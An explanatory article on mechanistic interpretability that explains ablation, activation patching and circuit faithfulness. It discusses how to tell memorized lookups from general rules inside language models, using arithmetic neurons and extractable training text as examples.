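# Telling memorized lookups from general mechanisms when a model's behavior is localized

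## What it means to locate a behavior in part of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of the work is localization, in which a researcher picks a behavior, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers, and searches for the parts of the network that produce it. Often only a few parts out of many thousands matter for a small set of inputs.

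When a behavior is localized to certain parts of a network, those parts may store answers to particular training examples, much as a printed multiplication table stores products. Or they may carry out a narrow computation that also gives right answers on inputs that were not in the training data. The difference affects what the network can do with new inputs and what is lost when someone deletes those parts. The usual localization experiments often cannot distinguish the two cases because of what they measure.

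### Units and circuits

A neural network does arithmetic in a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each input.

Most of the research discussed here concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) consist of neurons and process each token position separately. Both kinds of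 layer add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

A unit is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off or alter separately: a neuron, a channel (a coordinate of the residual stream or of an attention head), an attention head, or a direction in the weights. A circuit is a subset of connected units that accounts for most of a model's behavior on a task.

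The classic circuit comes from GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, the right next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. Whether the circuit is small depends on what is counted. It includes 18% of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1% of the combinations of head and token position.

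Units can be much smaller than attention heads. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, and looked for circuits made of individual neurons and channels. One circuit, with 12 units and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening quote, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Circuits in these networks were about sixteen times smaller than circuits for the same tasks in ordinary networks of equal quality, so the size of a circuit partly reflects how the network was trained.

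### Switching units off and swapping their outputs

Ablation means switching a unit off to see what changes. The researcher runs the model normally and records its score on the task. The researcher then runs it again, overwriting the unit's output with a fixed value while the rest of the network computes as usual, and compares the two scores.

Zero is an arbitrary choice for the fixed value. Later units may depend on the ablated unit's average output, which zeroing also removes. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results and instead used the unit's average output over a set of reference sentences. This average keeps information that is constant across the set, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes information that varies, such as which name it is.

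Activation patching replaces the fixed value with the unit's output on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the output of every unit.
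3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but at one unit insert the saved Louvre output.
4. Measure how far the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
5. Repeat for each unit of interest.

If the swap moves the answer toward "Paris", the unit carries information about which landmark the sentence names. A unit that only detects that the sentence is in English has the same output in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing. To find that unit, the researcher would use an Italian sentence about the Colosseum as the second prompt. The choice of second prompt therefore partly defines the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localization methods, makes this point about the Mary-and-John sentences, noting that if the second prompt swaps in a random name, the model's task becomes preferring the right name to a random one.

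### Faithfulness

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, the standard check is to ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behavior remains. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *M* as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here *m(C)* is the score of the circuit alone, *m(M)* the score of the full model, and *m(∅)* the score with everything ablated. The score is usually a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. Subtracting *m(∅)* removes the part of the circuit's score that the model would get even with everything ablated.

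A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, report 0.96 for the circuit that the language model Llama3-8B uses for arithmetic. Values above 1 also occur, because some units make the right answer less likely and a circuit that leaves them out can outscore the full model.

A faithfulness score depends heavily on how the researcher ablates. The original score for the Mary-and-John circuit was 87%, calculated with a similar ratio that omitted the baseline. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed it with other reasonable methods and got values from below 0% to above 100%. Scores on single sentences also varied widely, so a respectable average can result from large overshoots and undershoots that cancel. They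 traced one cause of the dependence on method in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Patching in the value from another input therefore does no damage, while zeroing destroys the information. Whether the connection counts as part of the circuit thus depends on the choice of ablation, and a faithfulness score means little if the method isn't reported.

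### Necessary, sufficient, selective

The claim "these units do the task" can mean that the units are necessary, sufficient, or selective. They are necessary if the behavior fails without them, sufficient if it continues when only they are working, and selective if other behaviors continue without them.

Ablating the units tests whether they are necessary for the behavior, and ablating everything else tests whether they are sufficient. Patching offers a version of each test. Inserting outputs from an altered prompt into a normal run shows what breaks, and inserting normal outputs into a run on the altered prompt shows what recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. Suppose a unit fires only when units A and B both fire. Breaking A alone stops it, but restoring A alone in a broken run doesn't bring it back, because B is still broken. If either A or B is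 enough to make the unit fire, breaking A alone has no effect, but restoring A alone repairs the output.

Restoring is also the weaker test of sufficiency. In a made-up network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", restoring one late neuron's saved output brings the answer back even though the network also needs an earlier attention head, because that output already includes the head's contribution.

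In real networks, any one of several components is often enough to produce a behavior. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else took over the copying. An ablation with little effect is therefore poor evidence that a unit was idle. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits for both sufficiency and necessity on 16 story prompts. A median of 12 neurons was enough for a faithfulness of 0.95. Ablating circuits of 20 neurons cut the probability of the right word to a fifth or less on 11 of the prompts, but much of it remained on some of the others. In those cases the circuits were sufficient but not necessary, because other routes through the network supported the same word. Gao and colleagues found stronger evidence of both properties for the quote-closing circuit and its companions.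 The model could still do the tasks when everything else was removed, and deleting the circuits severely harmed its performance.

Neither test measures selectivity. Zeroing an entire layer may well break addition, but it will also break much else. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested selectivity in small transformers that had learned two rules. One cue required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other required it to answer from a fixed table learned in training. In six of the seven models that mastered both rules, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but spared table lookup, while ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. Each ablation is a control for the other, which rules out general damage as the explanation.

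Most units in large models have less specific roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Even in the quote-closing circuit, the four central components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A claim of selectivity therefore holds only for the other behaviors that someone has checked. The same limit applies to patching in general. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results don't describe behavior outside the prompts tested.

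### An invented example

In an invented case, a language model answers 1,000 two-digit additions correctly. A researcher zeroes 15 neurons and repeats the test. The model now gets only 20 of the sums wrong, and all 20 pair a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, such as 36 + 49 or 79 + 16.

There are 90 two-digit numbers, so there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 possible additions, counting 36 + 49 and 49 + 36 separately. Nine of the numbers end in 6 and nine end in 9, so 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 of the additions, or 2%, combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. A test of 1,000 sums should contain about 20 of them. We'll assume this test contained exactly 20, which means that every such sum in it failed.

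The 15 neurons are necessary for the tested sums. They are also selective with respect to the other 980 additions, though nobody has checked subtraction or ordinary prose. Nobody has tested whether they are sufficient, but they surely wouldn't be on their own, since other units have to supply the digits.

The neurons may store 20 answers from the training data, or they may apply a rule for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, where the answer ends in 5 and a ten carries over.

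| Additions | If the neurons store 20 answers | If they apply a rule for the digit pair |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 that failed | fail | fail |
| The other 980 in the test | unaffected | unaffected |
| The 142 remaining 6-and-9 sums, untested | unaffected | fail |

The readings differ only in the last row, where there are no data. The neat pattern of failures rules out coincidence, but it doesn't establish that the network uses a rule. A network may well store similar inputs in overlapping units, and a researcher who found the 15 neurons by patching on 6-and-9 sums would have selected for the pattern in advance. Running the 142 missing sums might not settle the matter either. A model's training data can easily include all 8,100 additions, and then 162 stored answers would produce the same failures as a rule. The researcher therefore also needs to know what the training data contained.

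More localization on the same 1,000 sums would also fail to distinguish memorized lookups from a general mechanism. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros, or patching instead of ablating, would identify more exactly which units matter for these inputs, but either kind of mechanism could have a compact and faithful circuit. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found circuits for reproducing memorized Wikipedia passages that used at most 5% of a model's connections. They required each circuit to keep at least 85% of the model's performance. The arithmetic circuit of Nikankin and colleagues passes the same kind of test, and they attribute its answers to narrow rules.

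The difference matters most when someone wants to delete something from a model. Deleting a stored answer, such as a person's phone number, changes what the model does with one item, and proving it requires showing that no wording of the question brings the item back. Deleting a skill changes what the model does with an open-ended class of inputs, most of which nobody has written down, so the proof has to include new members of the class. In the example, if the neurons store answers, it is wrong to say that the model can no longer add numbers ending in 6 and 9, because 142 such sums are unaffected. If the neurons apply a rule, it is wrong to say that the edit removed 20 training records, because the neurons held no such records and the edit broke 142 sums that nobody meant to change.

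## Definitions of memorized lookup, rule of thumb and general mechanism

Whether the 15 neurons in the invented example store sums or apply a rule depends on what they do with sums that were not in the training data. A memorized lookup is a set of stored input-to-answer pairs, so it doesn't help with inputs absent from training. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, covers a limited class of inputs, including ones the model never saw. A general mechanism is a computation that works on new inputs of its kind, and the model may reuse it for other tasks. Heuristics and general mechanisms differ by degree, in how wide a range of inputs they cover.

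Most research on memorization uses other definitions, which apply to training examples instead of parts of a network.

### Leaving out one example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorization by comparing models trained with and without a given example. For a training algorithm *A* and a dataset *S* of inputs *x* with labels *y*, the memorization score of example *i* is

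$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here *h* is a trained model and *S* with the superscript is the dataset without example *i*. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the random initial weights. Suppose models trained on the full dataset label a certain photograph correctly in 95% of runs, and models trained without it do so in 10%. The score is then 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed threshold, such as 0.5. If models trained without the photograph labeled it correctly in 93% of runs, the score would be only 0.02, because the other examples would usually be enough to predict the label.

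Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that measuring this directly for 50,000 examples, with reasonably precise scores, would take millions of training runs. They instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, giving each model a random 70% of the data. Each photograph was in the training data for about 1,400 models and missing for about 600, so they could use the same set of models to compare results with and without each photograph. About 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more.

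A high memorization score does not imply a memorized lookup, because the model may have learned a rule of thumb from a single example. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of photographs, each made up of a memorized training photograph and a test photograph that usually looked like it. Training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points. Feldman's explanation is that many kinds of image are so rare that a dataset contains only one example of each. A model that fits this example also does better on unseen images of the same kind.

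A low score doesn't imply a rule either. If the dataset contains two copies of an example, leaving one out changes little, even when the network stores the answer.

### Extractable passages

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so researchers usually test whether a finished model can reproduce its training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a passage as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, given the *k* tokens that precede the passage in the training data, continues with exactly that passage. The model must generate the token with the highest logit at every step. If the training data include "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with those four words of context.

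A common version of the test, from *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), prompts the model with 32 tokens of a passage and compares the next 32 tokens it generates with the original. The passage's memorization score is the share of tokens that match, and the passage counts as memorized only if the score is 1.

Such a strict requirement makes the test fragile. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, sampled from a published list of extractable passages and failed to reproduce 10–20% of the sample. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and they suspected small numerical differences between computers and software. Text before the prompt can also change the result. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that some passages remain extractable when another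 document precedes the prompt, while others, mostly borderline cases, become extractable or stop being so.

### Text that a model can reproduce without storing it

A model can also pass the extraction test on text it never stored. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) measured how often this happens by also testing text that was not in the training data. The language model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings from unseen Wikipedia text about 24% as often as endings it had trained on, so predictability alone would account for about 24% of the trained endings it gets right.

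In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models and collected the 50-token passages that each model could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted passages. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random few of these and found near-copies of each one. They then repeated the experiment with a much stricter filter, which deleted any window of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage. Models trained on this data still completed about 1% of the passages, and these were more often simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

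A model retrained without an exact passage may still produce it for two different reasons. If the data contains near-copies, the model may well have stored the text from one of them. If the passage is a sequence of Roman numerals, the model only has to continue the sequence. Deleting the passage and retraining therefore doesn't separate the two cases.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted passages by the likely reason that a model can reproduce them. They studied the Pythia language models, whose training data are public, and divided the extractable 64-token passages into three classes:

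- Recited passages have at least six copies in the training data. Software licenses and Bible verses are typical.
- Reconstructed passages repeat a short phrase or count upward, as in "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
- Recollected passages are the rest, which have few copies and follow neither pattern.

A model can reconstruct a passage that never appeared in training, so reconstruction belongs with heuristics and general mechanisms, even though the extraction test counts reconstructed passages as memorized. Recited passages were the majority at every model size. The recollected share rose from 4.5% in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest, while the number of reconstructed passages barely grew. That fits the idea that a model needs little capacity to continue a pattern but a lot to store rare text.

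Prashanth and colleagues assigned the classes by counting copies and checking the text for patterns. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the classes match differences inside the models. They recorded attention weights, which describe how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, and trained small image classifiers to identify a passage's class from these weights. If the classes correspond to different mechanisms, the classifiers should distinguish the classes.

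The classifiers often couldn't tell the classes apart, and recollected passages were the hardest to classify. The classifiers' F1 score, which penalizes both false assignments and missed members, was 64.7% on the worst class. It rose to 89.0% when Dentan and colleagues used only three classes: not memorized, guessed and recalled. They call a passage guessed if it follows a counting or repeating pattern, or if its second half shares much of its wording with the first. One example is a list of nearly identical file paths in source code. Prashanth and colleagues counted it as recollected because it had five copies in the data, but most of each new line can be copied from the line above. Dentan and colleagues conclude that models guess a significant share of extractable passages, and that verbatim memory of text seen only a few times may be an illusion.

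There is good evidence that much extractable text is predictable from its own first half, but weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms. Repeated wording produces a visible pattern in attention weights whether or not the model has stored the passage, so the classifiers may partly be detecting the repetition itself. Dentan and colleagues also left out the MLPs and did no ablations.

### What a "memorization circuit" can be

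The two standard definitions of memorization apply to data, not to parts of a model. A leave-one-out score is defined for an example, given a training algorithm and a dataset, and extractability is defined for a passage, given a trained model and its training data. Calling a circuit or a neuron a memorization unit therefore requires a further definition.

The weakest meaning is a circuit that the model uses while reproducing extractable text. Lasy and colleagues identified circuits of this kind, starting from 4,047 Wikipedia passages that a small language model reproduced perfectly. The examples they print are mostly short biographies of athletes, with formulaic openings such as "is a Polish weightlifter", so a circuit found on these passages may partly serve to complete formulaic biographies. They also found that the circuits for blocking memorized text, identified on Wikipedia, worked on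 program code, emails and web pages. A store of Wikipedia passages couldn't do that, so these circuits must partly serve reproduction more generally. The circuits for triggering memorized text transferred less well.

In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) proposed a score for single units in networks that learn from images without labels. The score measures how sensitive a unit is to individual training images. A high score suggests that the unit is specialized, but it doesn't by itself show that training on the image produced the response. A unit that detects a rare texture might respond just as strongly to a new image with the same texture.

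The term "memorized lookup" is least ambiguous when a network's designers decide in advance where it will memorize. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in which some neurons were active only for particular training examples. The training data included noisy labels, deliberately wrong answers that a model can fit only by memorizing them. Switching off the reserved neurons reduced accuracy on the noisy labels from 99% to 3% on one dataset, with little effect on the correctly labeled images. In an ordinary network, nobody has assigned the neurons this way, so researchers have to infer what they do.

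### The lookup-table argument

One might hope to recognize a lookup by inspecting its units. Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in a Google DeepMind post on fact recall, argue that a pure lookup has little in it to recognize. Their team had isolated five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, in which Pythia 2.8B finds an athlete's sport from the athlete's name. They could not work out how the layers did it, and the argument is their account of why. It has five steps:

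1. In a pure memorization task, known examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't reveal Donovan Mitchell's team.
2. Inputs have features specific to one example or a few closely related ones ("is Michael Jordan") and features that many examples share ("first name is George").
3. In a pure memorization task, no shared feature of the input helps to determine the answer. If one did, the model could use it on new inputs, which the first step rules out.
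4. Any intermediate result that affects the answer is therefore an arbitrary mixture of single-example features, such as a number that happens to be high for 40 unrelated athletes.
5. A circuit explanation needs intermediate results that people can describe. Since there are none, the only complete explanation is the list of inputs and answers.

It is tempting to reverse the argument and say that a neuron stores a list if a list describes everything it does. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that such a list exists for every neuron. If a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, its output *a* on a name *x* is

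$$a(x) = 3 \cdot [x = \text{LeBron James}] + 1 \cdot [x = \text{Aaron Judge}] + \dots$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. This works for any neuron, as long as the set of inputs is finite. A neuron that detects vertical edges also has a list of outputs, one for each image in a collection. Each of the 15 neurons in the addition example has a table of 8,100 outputs, and the table is exact whether the neuron stores sums or applies a rule. Recording more activations therefore can't settle the question.

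The third step concerns only the task, so it doesn't establish what the network does. Addition problems share many useful features, such as their final digits, but a network could still store each sum separately. The converse of the fifth step does not follow, because a researcher who finds no describable steps may have missed them.

In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team looked for intermediate results in the same five layers. One neuron was clearly more active on baseball players than on other athletes, and ablating it raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. A neuron with a clear label can still be part of a lookup, so this one doesn't contradict the fourth step. "Plays baseball" describes the neuron well, but playing baseball is the answer the layers are supposed to find, not a clue contained in the name.

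Performance dropped when the team cut the connections between the layers, so the lookup also took more than one step. They considered a two-stage process in which early layers scramble names, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer resemble each other, and later layers match the scrambled names to sports. The evidence was mixed, because early layers partly removed the resemblance but already contained some information about the sport. If the proposal is even partly right, the steps of a lookup can have a purpose we can describe, even though their contents mean nothing to a reader.

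### Rules with exceptions

Many tasks fall between pure memorization and full generality. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call them memorization with rules of thumb and give English plurals as an example. Adding "s" works for most nouns, but a speaker has to memorize "children".

The first step of the argument fails for regular plurals, because known examples help with new ones. A model that has learned the rule can form the plural of a made-up noun such as "blorp". The third step also fails for regular plurals, so it makes sense to look for units that represent the rule. All five steps still apply to irregular plurals.

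A single network can therefore contain a heuristic and a lookup for the same task, and ablation should distinguish them. Removing the stored exceptions should turn "children" into "childs" but leave "blorps" intact, while removing the rule should break "blorps" but not "children". The effect on "cats" is harder to predict because the network may also have stored common regular plurals, so only the made-up noun gives a clean test of the rule.

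Even recalling which sport an athlete plays is not pure memorization. The last token of the athlete's name predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess, perhaps because names reflect cultural background. So labeling a whole task as memorization doesn't establish what any particular unit does.

### Coverage, new inputs and reuse

Researchers who call a unit general may mean that it applies to many inputs, that it works on unseen inputs, or that other tasks reuse it. These properties can occur separately. The baseball neuron is used for many players, but it can't help identify the sport of a player who wasn't in the training data, except through clues in the name. A rule for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 applies to only 2% of two-digit additions, but it works on new ones. A stored fact, such as the capital of France, can be useful in quizzes, translations and travel plans without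 helping with any other country.

It is easy to mistake reuse for generality of the second sort. In the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic describe a unit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same unit is active in some academic citations, where the model works out a journal's publication year from its volume number. Replacing it with the unit for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B, which finds the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 and converting 14 to February.

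The Anthropic researchers call their unit a "lookup table" feature. The name is accurate if an input is a pair of final digits, because the unit then holds one entry, which maps 6 and 9 to 5. The same unit applies a heuristic if an input is a whole sum, because that entry also works for sums the model may never have seen. Whether a unit is a lookup or a heuristic depends on what counts as an input, so researchers who claim memorization should specify the inputs. In the invented example, an input is a whole sum.

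### The held-out test

Suppose that the training data in the example contained 100 of the 162 sums that pair a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. The other 62 are held out, meaning that the model never trained on them. A researcher tests all 162 sums before and after ablating the 15 neurons.

| Sums | If the neurons store answers: before → after | If they apply a rule: before → after |
|---|---|---|
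| 100 in the training data | right → wrong | right → wrong |
| 62 held out | depends on other units → no change | right → wrong |

Both readings predict the same result on the trained sums, but they predict different effects of ablation on the held-out sums. Accuracy before the ablation isn't enough to choose between them, because it measures the whole model. If the model gets all 62 held-out sums right, something in it generalizes, but that may be a separate mechanism, while the 15 neurons only store answers. If the model gets all 62 wrong before the ablation, the neurons don't apply a working rule to new sums, and ablation can't reduce accuracy any further.

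Comparing the two groups of sums also reduces the problem of backup units. If other units can take over a missing rule, the model should still get both trained and held-out sums right. If it fails the trained sums but still gets the held-out sums right, that is therefore good evidence for stored answers. Sixty-two sums are enough for a useful estimate, because if they are randomly selected and none of them fails, the true failure rate for such sums is probably below about 5%.

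The 162 sums are 81 pairs of numbers, each in two orders. If the researcher holds out 36 + 49 but leaves 49 + 36 in the training data, a network that ignores order could answer both from one stored entry. The researcher should therefore hold out 31 pairs in both orders, which gives the 62 sums. Near-copies are also a risk, as the deleted passages of Liu and colleagues show, so the researcher should search the training data for the same sums written in words or appearing in price lists and tables.

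The result may also fall between the two predictions, with the ablation breaking, say, 25 of the 62 held-out sums. The neurons might apply a narrower rule than the final digits suggest, such as one that works only when the total is below 100. Sorting the failures by total would give a first indication, and testing the narrower rule would require new held-out sums.

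## How models add numbers with narrow units that work on new inputs

Language models do arithmetic with a small share of their neurons, many of which respond only to a narrow class of problems. Most of the evidence suggests that these neurons apply rules, although a store of memorized training answers might look similar. Researchers disagree about how the neurons produce a sum.

### Finding the neurons

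Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt has four tokens: a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign, as in "226 - 68 =". They kept only problems that the model got right and whose numbers and answer each fit in one token. For each of the four operators, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it.

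To measure how much each component matters, they used activation patching with a random second problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They then compared the probabilities of the two answers before and after the swap. If *p* is the probability of 158 and *q* is the probability of 38, the effect is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{q_{\text{after}}}{q_{\text{before}}} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}} - 1\right)\right]$$

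The first term grows as 38 becomes more probable, and the second grows as 158 becomes less probable. If a swap raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers that of 158 from 80% to 40%, the terms are 2 and 1, and the effect is their average, 1.5.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20. MLPs in the second half of the network then compute the answer. A simple classifier could predict the answer from the activations only at the last token, and only from layer 16 onward. The circuit's faithfulness averages 0.96 across the operators, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction.

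Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, was enough for high faithfulness when they replaced the other neurons in those layers with average values. Over 16 layers, that is about 3,200 neurons for each operator.

The reported figure of roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons being unique to it probably overstates the specialization. It seems to come from comparing two operators' lists of important neurons. On average, 54% of the neurons that appear on at least one list appear on both. Since each list has 3,200 neurons, two lists with that overlap share about 2,240, or 70% of each list. At most about 30% of an operator's important neurons can therefore be unique to it.

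### How weak rules pick out one answer

A neuron's input weights determine which problems activate it, and its output weights determine which tokens it makes more or less likely. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers up to 300 and translated its output weights into tokens. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, to a pattern of digits such as a 6 in the tens place, or to two equal numbers. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later neurons without making any particular answer more likely.

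None of these rules can answer 226 − 68 alone. A simplified case with three rules shows how they combine. The first rule is that of the neuron in layer 24. The other two are invented, but they are of kinds that Nikankin and colleagues looked for. Suppose that each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it:

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
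|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each rule supports many wrong answers, but only 158 fits all three, so the model outputs 158. The same three rules would support 158 for 300 − 142, whether or not that problem was in the training data. With numbers up to 300, 4,216 subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron that is active on most of them is poorly suited to storing the answer to just one.

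Nikankin and colleagues labeled neurons systematically by comparing the problems that fit a rule with an equal number of problems that activated a neuron most. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, they labeled the neuron with that rule. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule.

This criterion is loose because the researchers chose the kinds of rule after looking at neurons, each kind has many versions, and up to 40% of a neuron's top problems can violate its rule. The labels may also depend on how the problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same labeling to neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for arithmetic written as plain symbols, Python code and word problems. On average, only 30.6% of these neurons got exactly the same labels in all three formats, although most of the labels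 overlapped. A label such as "result between 150 and 180" therefore describes a tendency, and the neuron may not respond to many problems that fit it.

### Why removing one kind of rule does limited damage

If the rules cause the right answers, removing one should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by zeroing all the neurons labeled with a given rule and measuring accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell more on those that fit, but even there it fell by only 29 points on average, from about 95%.

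One reason is that neurons with a given label don't respond to every problem that fits their rule, so some of those problems never depended on them. The other is that several unrelated rules also support the right answer. Without the "between 150 and 180" column in the table, 158 would tie with 188, but a real model has many other rules that can break the tie.

In a second experiment, the researchers accounted for this overlap by removing neurons from all the rules that each problem fits. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and in saved copies from as early as step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model first did arithmetic reasonably well. Nikankin and colleagues therefore found no sign that the model first relied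 on some other mechanism, such as stored answers, and later replaced it with rules.

In a comparison of 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right and 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones matched more heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit. The errors therefore seem to come from weak support for the right answer rather than a missing rule. This is some evidence against a simple lookup table, which would be expected to fail on problems that have no entry.

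### Stored entries for pairs of digits

A rule can itself depend on a stored answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the unit for numbers ending in 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs with 30 million "features". These are artificial neurons that are each active on few inputs and are often easier to describe than the model's own neurons. They traced how the features influence each other, then checked the result by changing the corresponding activations in the original model. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

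For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum: features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for "sum near 92". The other finds the last digit: the feature for 6 and 9 leads to a feature for "ends in 5". The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school, but the researchers found no such step inside it.

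There is a mathematical reason why a network might need such narrow features. Suppose a neuron receives a contribution *u(a)* from the first number and *v(b)* from the second, and is active when their sum *z(a, b)* is positive. Then

$$z(1,4) + z(2,3) = z(1,3) + z(2,4)$$

because each side contains the same four contributions. If the neuron is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the neuron must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A neuron of this type can't directly detect that a sum is 5. The network first needs narrower units, such as one for each pair of digits, and can then combine their outputs. A narrow unit may therefore be a necessary step in a general computation. The restriction is weaker in models such as Llama, whose neurons multiply two of these sums together.

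Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 feature active in a wide range of text. In one table of astronomical measurements, each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes and the current one starts at minute 6, so the model predicts minute 45. In the citation example, adding the volume number, 36, to the year before the journal's founding, 1959, gives 1995. The evidence is stronger for the citation, where swapping the feature for another changed the predicted year. For the table, the researchers report only that the feature is active where a 5 is likely to come next.

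Addition features can also contribute to intermediate results. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push the model toward answering 9. When the prompt indicates that a multiplication follows, they also activate features that use the 9 to reach 27.

The 6-and-9 feature is thus both a stored answer for one pair of digits and a reusable part of a mechanism for adding larger numbers. Addition on paper also builds a general method from memorized answers. A pupil who has memorized the sums of single digits and learned to carry can add numbers of any length.

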